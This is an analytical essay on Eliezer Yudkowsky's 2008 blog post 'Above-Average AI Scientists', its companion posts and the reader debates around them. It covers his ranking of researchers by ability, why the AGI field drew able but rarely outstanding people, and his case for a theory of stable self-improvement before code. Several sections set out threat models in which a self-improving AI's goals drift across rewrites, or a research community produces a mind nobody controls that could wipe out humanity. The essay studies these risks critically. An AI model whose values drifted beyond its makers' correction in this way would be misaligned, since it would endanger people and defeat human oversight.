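# Yudkowsky's "Above-Average AI Scientists": why ordinary brilliance is not enough for Friendly AI

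## Friendly AI in 2008 and the idea of levels of ability

*Above-Average AI Scientists* is a blog post that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 28 September 2008. It discusses the researchers who were then trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky rated most of them above the ordinary scientist but well below the top names in AI, and he tried to explain why the field attracted the people it did. He opened with a separate and harsher claim, which concerned Friendly AI, his name for a self-improving AI whose goals are reliably good for people and remain so as it changes itself. He recalled having trouble explaining to an eager volunteer for Friendly AI that the man "didn't have a hope".

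Both claims depend on Yudkowsky's argument, in his posts of the previous two days, that ability comes in levels and that an able enough observer can recognize a person's level from their conversation or writing. He never specified how to measure these levels.

The posts ran on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement whose main writers were Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Several of the best objections are in the readers' comments. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The phrase goes back to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one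 day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would soon far surpass human intelligence.

### A small field with an old ambition

The AGI researchers of 2008 saw themselves as returning to AI's original goal. According to the abstract of *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008), the proceedings of their first conference, the founders of AI set out to build "thinking machines" but found the task harder than expected, and researchers then drifted toward systems that handle one narrow kind of problem. Mainstream AI in 2008 consisted mostly of such systems, such as programs that recognised speech or ranked web pages. Discussing anything more general was somewhat embarrassing. In a chapter he drafted in 2006 for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky wrote that in AI it was "daring enough" to discuss human-level machines openly.

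The AGI field was small. Its conference, AGI-08, took place in Memphis in March 2008 and accepted 49 papers. When Ben Goertzel (2007), one of the organisers, announced it on a mailing list, the only predecessor he mentioned was a small workshop in Bethesda the previous May. The organisers of AGI-09 capped attendance at 150. Some of the work was done in companies. Goertzel ran one called Novamente, which advertised its virtual characters as powered by AGI technology. *Ben Goertzel* (2008), a profile from nine days before Yudkowsky's post, puts its staff at twenty or more. The field had some ties to academic AI, and the closing panel of AGI-08 included John Laird, a well-established professor at the University of Michigan. Yudkowsky knew the field and had written *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for a book that Goertzel co-edited.

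### Why theory was to come before code

Yudkowsky differed from most of the people in Memphis in the order in which he wanted to do things. His early technical report *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* separated the question of how to create a mind at or above the human level from the question of whether creating it would do the world any good. Friendly AI was his name for work on the second question, which involved specifying what the machine should aim at and making that aim last. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) took up the first of these tasks and kept the word "Friendliness" for the objective itself. Yudkowsky also complained there that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading label and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The correction is useful because "Friendly AI" can suggest a good-natured robot.

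Yudkowsky wanted a theory because an AI's goals have to last through repeated redesigns. Suppose a machine can redesign itself. Its programmers can test the first version, but the first version writes the second, the second writes the third, and fairly soon only the previous design is checking whether the new one still has the old goals. Small chances of error then accumulate. If each rewrite independently preserves the goals with probability 0.99, they survive a hundred rewrites with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. (These numbers are only an illustration; Yudkowsky gave none.) Testing each version a little harder would raise that probability, but it would still fall with each rewrite. Preventing that decline would take a proof, or something close to one, that a given kind of rewrite cannot alter the goals. So in *Above-Average AI Scientists* he asked for "a sufficiently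 precise theory to permit stable self-improvement", and complained that nearly everyone in AGI was going straight to writing code.

Most software gets built by writing code immediately, running it, and repairing what breaks. This works as long as mistakes leave someone able to make the repairs, and Yudkowsky thought that a mistake in building Friendly AI would not. Yudkowsky (2006) opened his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* by saying that "by far the greatest danger" of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

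One commenter under the September post was unconvinced. He expected AGI to grow out of small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search, and pointed out that Google can keep improving its search engine without a precise theory of self-improvement. His example doesn't answer the argument above, because Google's engineers make the improvements and can stop when they dislike a result. His forecast is a more serious challenge, because the case for finishing the theory first is much weaker if people stay in charge of the improvements until very late. Nobody in 2008 had strong evidence about whether they would.

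### "The Level Above Mine"

The first of the two preparatory posts, dated 26 September, opens with a conversation about *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, which Yudkowsky had lent to a friend. The book is by E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who championed Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The friend compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire, because vampires in fantasy novels grow stronger with age. Yudkowsky knew exactly what he meant and asked whether he gave the same impression. The friend, somewhat awkwardly, apologized and said no.

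In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky generalized from this and a few similar episodes that people cannot tell apart levels of ability too far above their own. His other example is a stranger who earnestly told him that he was really bright and "ought to go to college". He suggested that everyone more than about one standard deviation above a person might start to blur together, but called this a "cool-sounding wild guess".

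If the guess were right and ability followed a bell curve, the top 16 per cent of humanity would look much alike to somebody of average ability. To somebody two standard deviations above average, who outranks about 98 people in a hundred, everyone more than three standard deviations above average would look much alike, which is roughly one person in 740. So even a very able judge would be unable to sort the people who matter most to the argument. Yudkowsky offered no data for the figure and did not say what the standard deviation measured. A day later, in *Competent Elites*, he suggested that journalists may fail to notice how able the powerful are "because you can't discriminate more than one level above your own". He was now treating the wild guess as a known fact, and had replaced "standard deviation" with "level".

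The rule is probably roughly true of impressions. A club chess player who loses to two grandmasters in thirty moves each can't tell from those games which of them is stronger, but he can find out by looking up their results against each other. An outsider can make similar comparisons in any field that keeps a decent record of who achieved what.

Yudkowsky also applied the rule to himself. He asked Marcello Herreshoff, who knew him well, whether Herreshoff had ever met anyone with substantially more native intelligence. Herreshoff named John Conway, the Cambridge and Princeton mathematician, whom he had met at a summer maths camp. *The Level Above Mine* considers possible explanations. One is that Yudkowsky had not yet mastered any subject as thoroughly as Conway had mastered his fields, so Herreshoff had never seen Yudkowsky's full ability. Another is that Conway's mind was specialised in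 a different direction and he would not do as well at AI research. The last is that Yudkowsky was "strictly dumber than Conway", in which case a young Conway who learned the basics would surpass him. Yudkowsky also feared that he had spent too much of his youth on things other than mathematics and would reach his limit at 40. He said he had accepted the worst of these possibilities, and cited as evidence that he was writing partly for a younger reader who might overtake him.

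All this makes it hard to read the posts as plain boasting. In the tougher ending, Yudkowsky refused to console himself with the thought that a person less brilliant than Jaynes or Conway can still do important work in a chosen field, because, he wrote, "that's not how it works". He gave no argument for this in the post, and the volunteer faced the same standard two days later.

### "Competent Elites"

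On 27 September Yudkowsky turned from himself to people he had met. He had grown up believing that executives and investors got ahead by charm and flattery, and meeting some of them shocked him out of it. His longest example was Steve Jurvetson, a partner in the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson. At a talk, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had compared defences against rogue nanomachines to biological immune systems. Yudkowsky was queuing to point out flaws in the analogy, but Jurvetson was ahead of him in the line and did it better. Jurvetson said that a trade-off between virulence and transmission keeps natural viruses in check, and that denser connections between populations produce larger pandemics.

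Yudkowsky roughly ranked people's ability from such encounters. At the bottom he put the ordinary researchers he met at a mainstream AI conference, who were "way below the level of the big names" though not visibly incompetent. Next came partners at lesser-known venture firms and the few members of Congress he had met. The partners could hold an interesting conversation but seldom sounded original. Above them he put the chief executives and hedge-fund traders at a private gathering, who understood faster than other people, made fewer mistakes and even seemed happier. At Jurvetson's level, Yudkowsky began to hear interesting thoughts that were new to him. He placed Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had directed the MIT AI Lab, at that level or higher, and Jaynes's book somewhere above them all.

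Yudkowsky acknowledged that his sample of executives was not representative. He had met them at events run by the kind of person who would invite him, and he talked to the interesting ones. The bottom level matters a good deal because it is the "average" in "above-average", but his evidence for it is weaker than his evidence for the top level. It comes from a single conference that he left early.

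Brooks is the strangest case in Yudkowsky's ranking. Yudkowsky thought Brooks's approach to AI was dreadful, could recall no striking idea from his talk, and had not spoken with him for long. In the post, he asked himself why Brooks had seemed so smart, and his best answer was that Brooks came across as "formidable, somehow".

### Whether anyone can judge levels this way

Hanson objected the same day in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that people at the top are good at seeming smart to each other, but said that judging whether they are more productive takes some measure other than how much they "sparkle". A commenter called Jeff2 added that chief executives get their jobs partly by seeming clever and inspiring, and proposed judging them as Yudkowsky had judged Jaynes, by what they had personally written or accomplished. Another commenter applied Yudkowsky's own rule to him,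 suggesting that if nobody can see more than one level up, perhaps he could not see how much more charismatic these people were than he was, and had mistaken their charisma for intellect.

The setting also matters. Readers reminded Yudkowsky that the essayist and investor Paul Graham had described venture capitalists far less favorably. A commenter named mfh suggested that Graham was describing how they behave with a founder who needs money, while Yudkowsky had met them at conferences. Both descriptions could be accurate, which would weaken the idea that a conversation reveals a fixed level of ability.

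Goertzel's objection, posted a day later under *Above-Average AI Scientists*, was more fundamental. He did not trust Yudkowsky to assess people who think very differently from himself. The people Yudkowsky ranked highly might simply be those who excel at the kind of thinking he most valued, and there may be other kinds he was poorly equipped to notice. Goertzel allowed that one can rank people at proving theorems or designing biology experiments. But nobody yet knew how to build AGI, so nobody knew which abilities it would require, and a scientist whom Yudkowsky dismissed as mediocre might be strong in the one that mattered. Goertzel offered this as a "maybe". He also admitted that he relied on his own impressions when hiring, and accepted that he would sometimes miss someone great. Both men had a stake in the dispute, since Goertzel led a project of the kind Yudkowsky was disparaging and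 Yudkowsky had a rival programme.

Yudkowsky began his reply by strengthening Hanson's point. If he judged intelligence by the same cues as the people who hand out jobs and reputations, then his finding that the famous seemed smart would confirm nothing. But he argued that some of his evidence could not be faked. He had talked mathematics with Steve Omohundro and Sebastian Thrun, two AI researchers he rated highly, and their mathematics was either right or wrong. Nor could Jurvetson have faked a good counterargument from biology. Yudkowsky had also met socially awkward people who were strong at mathematics, and he did not rate them low, as he would have if he were responding only to charm. He claimed only that he could draw gross distinctions correctly most of the time, which is a much weaker claim than being able to rank twenty nearly equal job candidates.

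Yudkowsky then asked what he should use instead of his impressions. Someone who throws out weak evidence is left with whatever he assumed beforehand rather than a neutral view. An interviewer who distrusts his impressions can fall back on a candidate's grades. Yudkowsky saw nothing comparable for AGI researchers, and if he assumed they were average scientists, he would be rating them lower than his impressions suggested.

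This is a decent defence of using impressions, and the point about mathematics is strong. But it doesn't support his impression of Brooks, with whom he reports no technical exchange. It also addresses a charge of fakery, when Hanson had asked about output. A person can win every argument at a conference and still produce little. Hanson had in effect named the missing standard, which is what people have actually made. Yudkowsky set accomplishments aside in the post as an unfair comparison for someone younger or working on a harder problem. That is reasonable enough for a field in which nobody had yet succeeded, but it leaves him with no independent way to check his impressions.

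Goertzel's worry largely stands. A judge can be perfectly accurate about large differences in ability while measuring the wrong ability. Yudkowsky had conceded as much two days earlier, when he wondered whether Conway might be far better than he was at mathematics but worse at AI. The method is also hard to refute. Yudkowsky wrote in *Above-Average AI Scientists* that telling these levels apart by eye requires "that one be of sufficient level", so a reader who sees no difference can be dismissed as unqualified to judge.

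Yudkowsky's appeal to gross distinctions also fits one of his judgments about the AGI researchers much better than the other. The gap between a typical conference-goer and the most admired people in AI may well be gross. But he put the average attendee at an AGI conference just one level above the average attendee at the mainstream conference he had walked out of. He gave no way to measure these levels, and a difference of one level is about the smallest his scale allows.

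## What the post of 28 September 2008 argues

Yudkowsky used these rankings in *Above-Average AI Scientists* to explain why the people trying to build AGI were able but seldom outstanding, and how much anyone should worry about them. Bensinger's *Original Sequences*, an index of the blog posts as they first appeared, lists the post as the eleventh of fourteen in a series about Yudkowsky's intellectual history. The 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* leaves it out. The online edition also omits *Competent Elites*, going straight from *The Level Above Mine* to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which Yudkowsky published on 30 September.

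### The volunteer and the creationist

The volunteer in the opening anecdote had a master's degree in chemistry. He told Yudkowsky that if this wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have little luck finding anyone to help him. Yudkowsky answered that a problem can demand more than anybody alive can supply. Even the best physicist in ancient Greece could hardly have imagined Newton. Two days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled realising that he himself was "not being graded on a curve". Other posts give his reasons for setting the bar for Friendly AI so high.

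James Miller, the economist who expected AGI to grow out of services like Google search, thought Yudkowsky had undervalued the chemist. Miller wrote in the comments that most of the benefits of innovation come from gradual improvements to existing products, and that fifty people just bright enough to get a master's in chemistry are worth far more for that work than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the Singularity Institute, asked whether it would be surprising to find a fiftyfold gap between the best mathematicians or programmers and those barely able to attempt the work, when the work is inventing new techniques. He said that even in ordinary corporate software, people differ about tenfold on many tasks, and the gap is hard to see because firms assign people to the work where they add most.

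Shulman also said that four geniuses with two hundred passable assistants may well outdo six geniuses, but that two thousand passable programmers wouldn't necessarily outdo the four geniuses and their assistants. Miller replied that the chemist could then learn to program and become one of the assistants. He also suggested judging productivity by salary, and asked whether Google would pay Yudkowsky fifty times what it paid an average engineer. Another commenter pointed out that Einstein's work had little short-term value, so his salary would have been a poor guide to his productivity.

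Miller was right about assistants, and Yudkowsky partly conceded this. Replying to Hanson in the same thread, he said he had never claimed that the AGI researchers couldn't contribute, only that they couldn't have "cracked it". He did not say the same of the volunteer, who had offered to help, not to solve the problem alone. Still, assistants are most useful once somebody has divided a problem into parts, and in 2008 Friendly AI had few parts that could be assigned to them.

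The post's next example, after the volunteer, is a man Yudkowsky met at one of the first AGI conferences. He led a funded project at a major corporation, with AGI as its declared goal. He had better credentials than Yudkowsky, more experience, plenty of computing power and probably at least three times the pay. People who told Yudkowsky that his work was pointless because somebody else would build AI first had someone like this in mind. So did the journalists who asked him whether the law should stop such people. Over lunch, Yudkowsky made a remark about evolutionary psychology and discovered that the man was a creationist who rejected evolution because it contradicted the Bible.

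Yudkowsky concluded that there was "no test you needed to pass" before starting an AGI project. One case is enough to show that, but not to show how able everyone else was, and Yudkowsky called the man an extreme example. He thought a much larger fraction of would-be AGI builders spoke reverently of the "spiritual" or saw nothing odd in talk of psychic powers, though he gave no count.

Yudkowsky thought a person's religion mattered to their engineering because building a mind requires explaining mental events entirely by parts that are not themselves mental. He held that anyone who had properly learned to do this would have given up the supernatural. He challenged his commenters to say whether somebody could know enough to build a mind from scratch, reliably and alone rather than by luck as one of a crowd, and still be a creationist. Goertzel, a lifelong atheist, said yes, because he thought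 understanding the mind was separate from beliefs about the origin of the universe. He said creationism might correlate with lower IQ on average, but too weakly to settle an individual case when better information about the person was available. Another commenter listed religious people who had made major contributions to the theory of rationality itself, including Thomas Bayes, the clergyman after whom Bayesian probability is named, and Robert Aumann, a devout game theorist with a Nobel prize.

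Bayes is a weak example, because he died almost a century before Darwin published, and Yudkowsky had already dismissed the same point about Newton as anachronistic. Aumann is a better example of a religious person doing first-rate formal work on reasoning, though his theorems don't depend on where minds came from. Evolution is the only process known to have produced a general intelligence, so rejecting it is at least some evidence against a person who proposes to produce another. The strength of that evidence depends on what else is known about the person, as Goertzel said, and Yudkowsky acted accordingly in a case he cared about. A mention of "weird psi experiments" in a recording of Steve Omohundro had shaken one commenter's faith in him. Yudkowsky answered that Omohundro had once corrected his understanding of Gödel's theorem, and that he didn't forget that sort of thing.

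### The should-universe

Meeting the creationist also changed how Yudkowsky thought about AGI researchers. He wrote that he had been living in the "should-universe", his name for the world as common sense says it ought to be. In that world, everyone working on AGI would think about consequences that last until the stars burn out, and would take on such a responsibility only because no higher authority existed to take it instead. Yudkowsky had noticed long before that most AGI researchers had no such thoughts, but he still described them as the ideal researcher "plus a diff", a programmer's word for a list of the differences between two versions of a file. He stopped describing them this way after he met the creationist.

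Yudkowsky started from people's actual histories and worked forward. His example was Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who at 12 had tried to write a program that would converse well enough to pass for human while obeying Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Aaronson finished the user interface but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question. Yudkowsky thought Aaronson tried because it seemed cool to make an AI and he did not quite see why it was hard. A list of the ways a 12-year-old falls short of the ideal AGI researcher would not explain why he tried.

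Yudkowsky explained the adults in much the same way. They knew that AGI was a big problem and that solving it would win applause. Most scientists also learn to regard religion as separate from research, so a creationist with a design for a thinking machine had no reason to ask whether he was the right person to build it. This explanation seems sound, and it turns a complaint about AGI researchers into a question about who would choose to work on AGI in 2008.

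### How the conference-goers compared

Yudkowsky wrote that the people at AGI conferences were strikingly "ordinary", by which he meant ordinary for able people. He placed them one level above the mainstream conference crowd and about even with partners at lesser-known venture firms. He put them clearly below two men he had met, John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Comparing himself with AGI researchers when he was young had left him "way too impressed" with himself.

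Yudkowsky allowed exceptions. One was a bright young man who "spoke fluent Bayesian", meaning that he thought easily in Jaynes's terms, though he turned out to work at a hedge fund. Another was Omohundro, who did not strike Yudkowsky as below Norvig or McCarthy. At the end of the post he also exempted anyone whom a fluent Bayesian recognises as another. This makes the generalisation hard to test, because any brilliant AGI researcher offered as a counterexample is probably exempt.

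The comparison is also uneven, because Yudkowsky set typical AGI researchers against the most admired people in mainstream AI. When he compared typical researchers from both groups, he rated the AGI researchers higher. He therefore had to explain a shortage of outstanding people, and a small field may have few of them simply because it is small. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI researcher in a hundred is in Norvig's class. A random group of 150, the cap on attendance at AGI-09, would contain one or two, and Yudkowsky had already found one, Omohundro.

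### The selection effect

Yudkowsky thought the shortage came from who chose to enter the field. In the early days, someone of McCarthy's ability would take on AGI because nobody knew it was difficult, and McCarthy eventually realised, with regret, that he couldn't do it. By 2008, someone like Norvig knew what he could and couldn't do, and made his career in mainstream AI. That left AGI with people who "fail to comprehend the difficulty". Some were programmers who turned up on the AGI mailing list wanting to build an enormous semantic net, a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links. Others were postdocs who dreamed of unveiling the first human-level AI and couldn't give up a design.

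Some invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose AGI has a difficulty of 10. Researchers estimate that difficulty correctly on average, with normally distributed errors, and enter the field if their estimate is below their own ability. Top researchers have an ability of 7 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. To enter, they must underestimate the difficulty by more than 3 points, or three standard deviations, which happens about 0.1 per cent of the time. Above-average researchers have an ability of 5 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. They must underestimate by more than 5 points, but that is only 1.67 standard deviations, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. Above-average researchers are therefore about 35 times as likely to enter, although they are further from being able to build AGI.

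| Difficulty | Spread of errors | Top researchers who enter | Above-average researchers who enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 for top, 3 for above-average | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 2 for both | 7% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 1 for top, 3 for above-average | 50% | 25% |

Ordinary researchers with ability 3 and a spread of 3 would enter the field about 1 per cent of the time. The rule can therefore reproduce what Yudkowsky reported, a field that is better than the mainstream average but has almost no one at the top.

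It does so only because the spreads differ. When both groups have a spread of 2, as in the middle row, the top researchers are about eleven times as likely to enter. So the argument depends on abler people judging difficulty better, and Yudkowsky gave little evidence that they do. McCarthy's history is a problem for this assumption. He was presumably just as able when he began as when he gave up, and years of failure corrected his judgement. By 2008, anyone in AI could read about those failures, whatever their level of ability.

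Yudkowsky could have reached the same result another way. Someone in Norvig's position has a good career to lose and may want a margin of safety before leaving it. If both spreads are 2 but top researchers enter only when the problem looks at least 3 points easier than they could manage, their rate of entry drops from 7 per cent back to 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky mentioned the "fame and fortune" in mainstream AI, but more as something that happens to such people than as a reason for their choice.

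Yudkowsky described a further pressure in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. People could claim to know how to build AGI, or work on narrow AI because they didn't know how, but the field had no respected place for those still trying to find out. Anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status at once. Such a field would tend to lose the people who understood the problem most accurately, even if they had joined intending to solve it.

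Aaronson defended his younger self in the comments, writing that even at the time he hadn't really expected to succeed. He had wanted to see how far he could get, and in a day he learned something about user interfaces. He thought budding computer scientists should spend a few days on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, because only a failed attempt gives a gut feeling for why it is hard. He added that the AGI researchers, who were at least building systems and playing with them, might succeed at something too. Yudkowsky replied that learning something is a much lower standard than building AGI, and that one can also learn by taking an alarm clock apart. He said that people who want to learn should get a textbook, and that people who set out to accomplish something shouldn't switch to "at least I'll learn" when they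 seem likely to fail. Another commenter objected that many very smart people learn more from failing at hard problems than from practising easy ones.

Yudkowsky was right that a project's educational value is no sign that it can reach its goal. But Aaronson's own recollection also made him a poor example. In the post, the boy tries because he doesn't see the difficulty, whereas Aaronson remembered half expecting to fail and trying anyway. Some of the AGI researchers may have done the same. If so, their presence in the field is weaker evidence of bad judgement than Yudkowsky supposed. Thirty years after his first attempt, Aaronson, in *Short letter to my 11-year-old self*, described spending a year at an AI company on a mathematical theory of how to keep AI from wreaking havoc, and being "still stuck".

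### Why the community worried him more than its members

Yudkowsky feared AGI researchers as a group, "the mob of them", though he did not regard them as ill-intentioned or "even dangerous, as individuals". A community can share partial successes and pile up hacks until it has something that works but that none of its members understands. His precedent was natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any insight, by keeping lucky changes and building on them. It selected for reproduction but had little precise control over the minds it produced, which went on to invent contraception. A community of engineers might "cough up" an AI in the same way, with about as little control over the result.

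In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a December 2008 list of his positions, Yudkowsky described the default outcome as an AI "built by researchers with shallow insights". Such an AI's values may already have drifted by the time it is smart enough to hold them fixed.

Yudkowsky put the average human engineer "at least six levels higher" than natural selection. One reader asked how this fit with the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein, a reference to Yudkowsky's view that human minds differ little on the full scale of possible minds. Yudkowsky explained that he had asked himself how many years of evolution an engineer could match in one year of work. A billion seemed too many and a million about right, which gave six levels because a million is ten to the sixth power. He said he had used a different scale to compare himself with Jaynes.

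Taken literally, the estimate that an engineer-year is worth a million years of evolution gives odd results. Life on Earth is roughly four billion years old, so evolution's work would equal 4,000 engineer-years. The attendees of a full AGI-09 conference could have done that much work in 27 years, and AI researchers had surely done more than that by 2008 without building a mind. The figure works better as a reminder that evolution, a very stupid process, succeeded once given enough time, and that engineers are much smarter.

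One commenter couldn't see why a crowd would be more dangerous than a single lab, since he thought involving more people made an invention safer. More people do catch more errors if some of them understand the system well enough to recognise one, but Yudkowsky's complaint was that none of them would understand it that well.

A commenter called Phil thought the greater danger was Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky believed he was smart enough to make a safe AI. Phil proposed scoring would-be builders by their intelligence, multiplied by the share of their answers that are good and divided by the share they believe are good. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time but thinks it is 90 would lose a third of his score. The formula is obviously flawed, because someone who is right 10 per cent of the time and knows it loses nothing, but the worry behind it is more reasonable. When another reader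 pointed out that Yudkowsky would build nothing without a formal proof of safety, Phil answered that Yudkowsky was more likely to convince himself he had a proof than to have one. Yudkowsky's own past gives this some support. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled making careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and realising in late 2002 that his 1997 proposals, so far as they were coherent, would have ended in disaster.

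### Five-year promises and future researchers

Yudkowsky thought that nobody could understand humanity's strategic situation without knowing what AGI researchers were like. He said this knowledge was why he didn't panic when yet another AGI project announced that it would have general intelligence in five years.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was being inconsistent. When celebrated AI researchers said that human-level AI was a long way off, Yudkowsky replied that they couldn't know. Yet after chatting with someone for a few minutes, he felt able to say that this person couldn't possibly contribute, as if he had the vision of the Sorting Hat in the Harry Potter books. Yudkowsky answered that judging people was vastly easier than timing the arrival of AI. The two positions are compatible, since someone can tell that a particular researcher won't succeed without knowing when anyone else will. But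 his calm was reasonable only about the announcements themselves. If the community as a whole might stumble into AGI, the weakness of each project promising it in five years is little evidence about whether AGI is five years away.

He also warned against assuming that future researchers would understand Friendly AI as poorly as present ones do, because a breakthrough might repopulate the field with "Norvig-class minds". The last row of the table shows how that could happen. If a breakthrough lowers the difficulty from 10 to 7, the problem is at the top researchers' level, and half of them enter the field. The share of above-average researchers who enter also rises, but only to about a quarter.

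Above-average researchers would still outnumber top ones after the breakthrough. If there are twenty above-average researchers for every top one, the ratio among those entering the field falls from about 700 to one before the breakthrough to about ten to one after it. Yudkowsky was rightly cautious in saying only that one can't "necessarily extrapolate" from the researchers of 2008. Newcomers of Norvig's ability would come because AGI had begun to look feasible, which alone would give them no reason to have thought about Friendly AI. The field could therefore become much better at building AGI well before it became any better at making it safe.

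## Why the bar was set so high, and how it shaped hiring up to 2013

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* and *What I Think, If Not Why* contain most of Yudkowsky's reasons for turning away the volunteer with the chemistry degree, though the second deliberately leaves out the justifications. Together, they give roughly the following argument.

1. Only a tiny share of the goals that a self-improving AI might end up with would be good for people.
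2. A single misstep in building one could be fatal.
3. Testing cannot guarantee that the AI has the values its makers intended.
4. The builders must therefore understand why it will be safe before they run it.
5. The problem is equally hard whether the builders' rivals are good or bad, so even the best team available can fail.
6. Hardly anybody has the talent to reach that understanding.

The claim about rare talent turns a requirement of the work into a requirement for the people doing it. It also has the least support, because people might gain the necessary understanding through training, time or teamwork instead.

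### A small target

Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on the blog, compared the target to a cryptographic key. Someone who has found the first 100 bits of a 150-bit key gains very little by finding ten more at the last minute, because the key doesn't work until every bit is right. Guessing the last 50 bits succeeds about once in 10^15 tries, and guessing the last 40 about once in 10^12, so the extra ten bits make success a thousand times more likely but still hopeless. Nesov thought human morality was complicated in this way, and that an AI would not fill in on its own whatever its makers left out. Yudkowsky wrote that he had wondered "Who's channeling me?" as he read the comment, before he saw Nesov's name.

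Another reader answered that most arrangements of a Boeing 747's parts don't fly, but that knowing this is little help in planning a flight. Goertzel developed a similar point in an October 2010 essay attacking what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of its friendliness would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel accepted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably care nothing for people. But nobody was proposing to pick one at random, and he saw no reason why an AGI that people had designed and taught should end up so far from human values. He doubted that such a proof was feasible, and wanted to build early AGI systems and study them to learn about their ethics.

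Goertzel was right that the number of possible bad minds proves very little. The risk depends on how close to the target an ordinary engineering project would land and how close it needs to be, and neither he nor Yudkowsky could measure these in 2010. His 747 comparison does not fully support him, though, because engineers learned which arrangements fly partly by studying crashes, and Yudkowsky's main worry was that nobody would survive an AI failure to study it.

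### What the builders would have to understand

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky called for techniques that would let an AI modify itself a billion times in a row without losing the guarantee on its values. If the modifications are independent, a 99 per cent chance that the values survive all of them requires each one to have no more than about a one in a hundred billion chance of going wrong. Testing cannot establish a rate that low, because even 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 billion trials without a failure, and the trials would have to cover versions of the AI that don't exist yet.

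When a reader asked whether any human could be 100 per cent certain of a design, Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't asking for certainty. He wanted an exact statement of what Friendliness meant at the root of the design, and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the first version had that property if its chips worked properly. He also wanted a theory of what happens when the AI modifies itself. He could imagine people attempting this and surviving, "but not anything short of that".

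He distinguished this from merely being formal. He wrote that many people label things they don't understand and then do logic with the labels. A page of symbols in which one symbol stands for "good for people" might look rigorous and still leave out everything difficult. This is probably his clearest account of the skill he was looking for, which includes more than mathematical ability.

### His own plans as the test case

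Yudkowsky's main evidence that careful and well-meaning people could get this wrong was himself. He had grown up thinking that the Singularity, the arrival of intelligence greater than human, would be too smart to be corrupted. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but did not stop, because he hadn't grasped that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had even argued that the risk of a fundamental mistake was worth tolerating. When he reexamined his 1997 designs in 2002, he saw that this risk would have killed him. He compared such arguments to clever reasons for stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, which seem much less clever after the mine explodes.

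This supports the demand for understanding fairly well, since Yudkowsky's good intentions and written reasons would not have saved him. But it is weak evidence that he lacked talent, because he was presumably no more gifted in 2002 than in 1997. By then he had learned more, spent years on the problem and finally taken the possibility of failure seriously. Somebody else might manage the same with a good teacher, or with colleagues who pointed out the danger sooner.

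In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky suggested that in 2000 he had been about as smart and knowledgeable as anyone could be while still charging ahead toward an unsafe AI. By 2002, he thought, he had got about as far as anyone could before stopping of their own accord. He concluded that there was a limit on "how smart you can be, and still be that stupid". He admitted that he was generalising from one data point, yet he called this limit the last thread on which humanity's doom hung. He hoped that anyone able enough to build AGI would also be able enough to slow down.

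One reader replied that oil company executives are evidently intelligent and effective, yet take large risks with other people's lives. They may have different goals, or work for institutions that do. The reply weakens Yudkowsky's hope more than it weakens the case for a high bar, since a team can meet any standard of intelligence and still lack a reason to be careful.

Yudkowsky's remark to Hanson under *Above-Average AI Scientists* that the AGI researchers "couldn't have cracked it" doesn't settle the question either. He was judging individuals as they were in 2008, and he gave no reason there to think that a team of them would fail given ten years and proper training.

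### Whether the careful team would come second

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to what he understood as Yudkowsky's plan to solve Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He thought people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and he expected the solution to take longer than the first powerful AGI. In Legg's view, Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first or affect the outcome, because it was one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg wanted to maximise the safety of whichever powerful AGI came first. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety.

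Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI was a kind of AGI research in which large parts of the solution space had been ruled out as unstable, so nobody could add safety later as a module. He told Legg to ignore his rivals and the time pressure and look at the problem: "Don't have enough time? Too bad." Nesov added that a plan known to have a 1 per cent chance of success would already count as a Friendly design, and that people should use it if doom were otherwise 99.9 per cent likely. But he didn't believe that anyone who rushed would know even that much about their chances.

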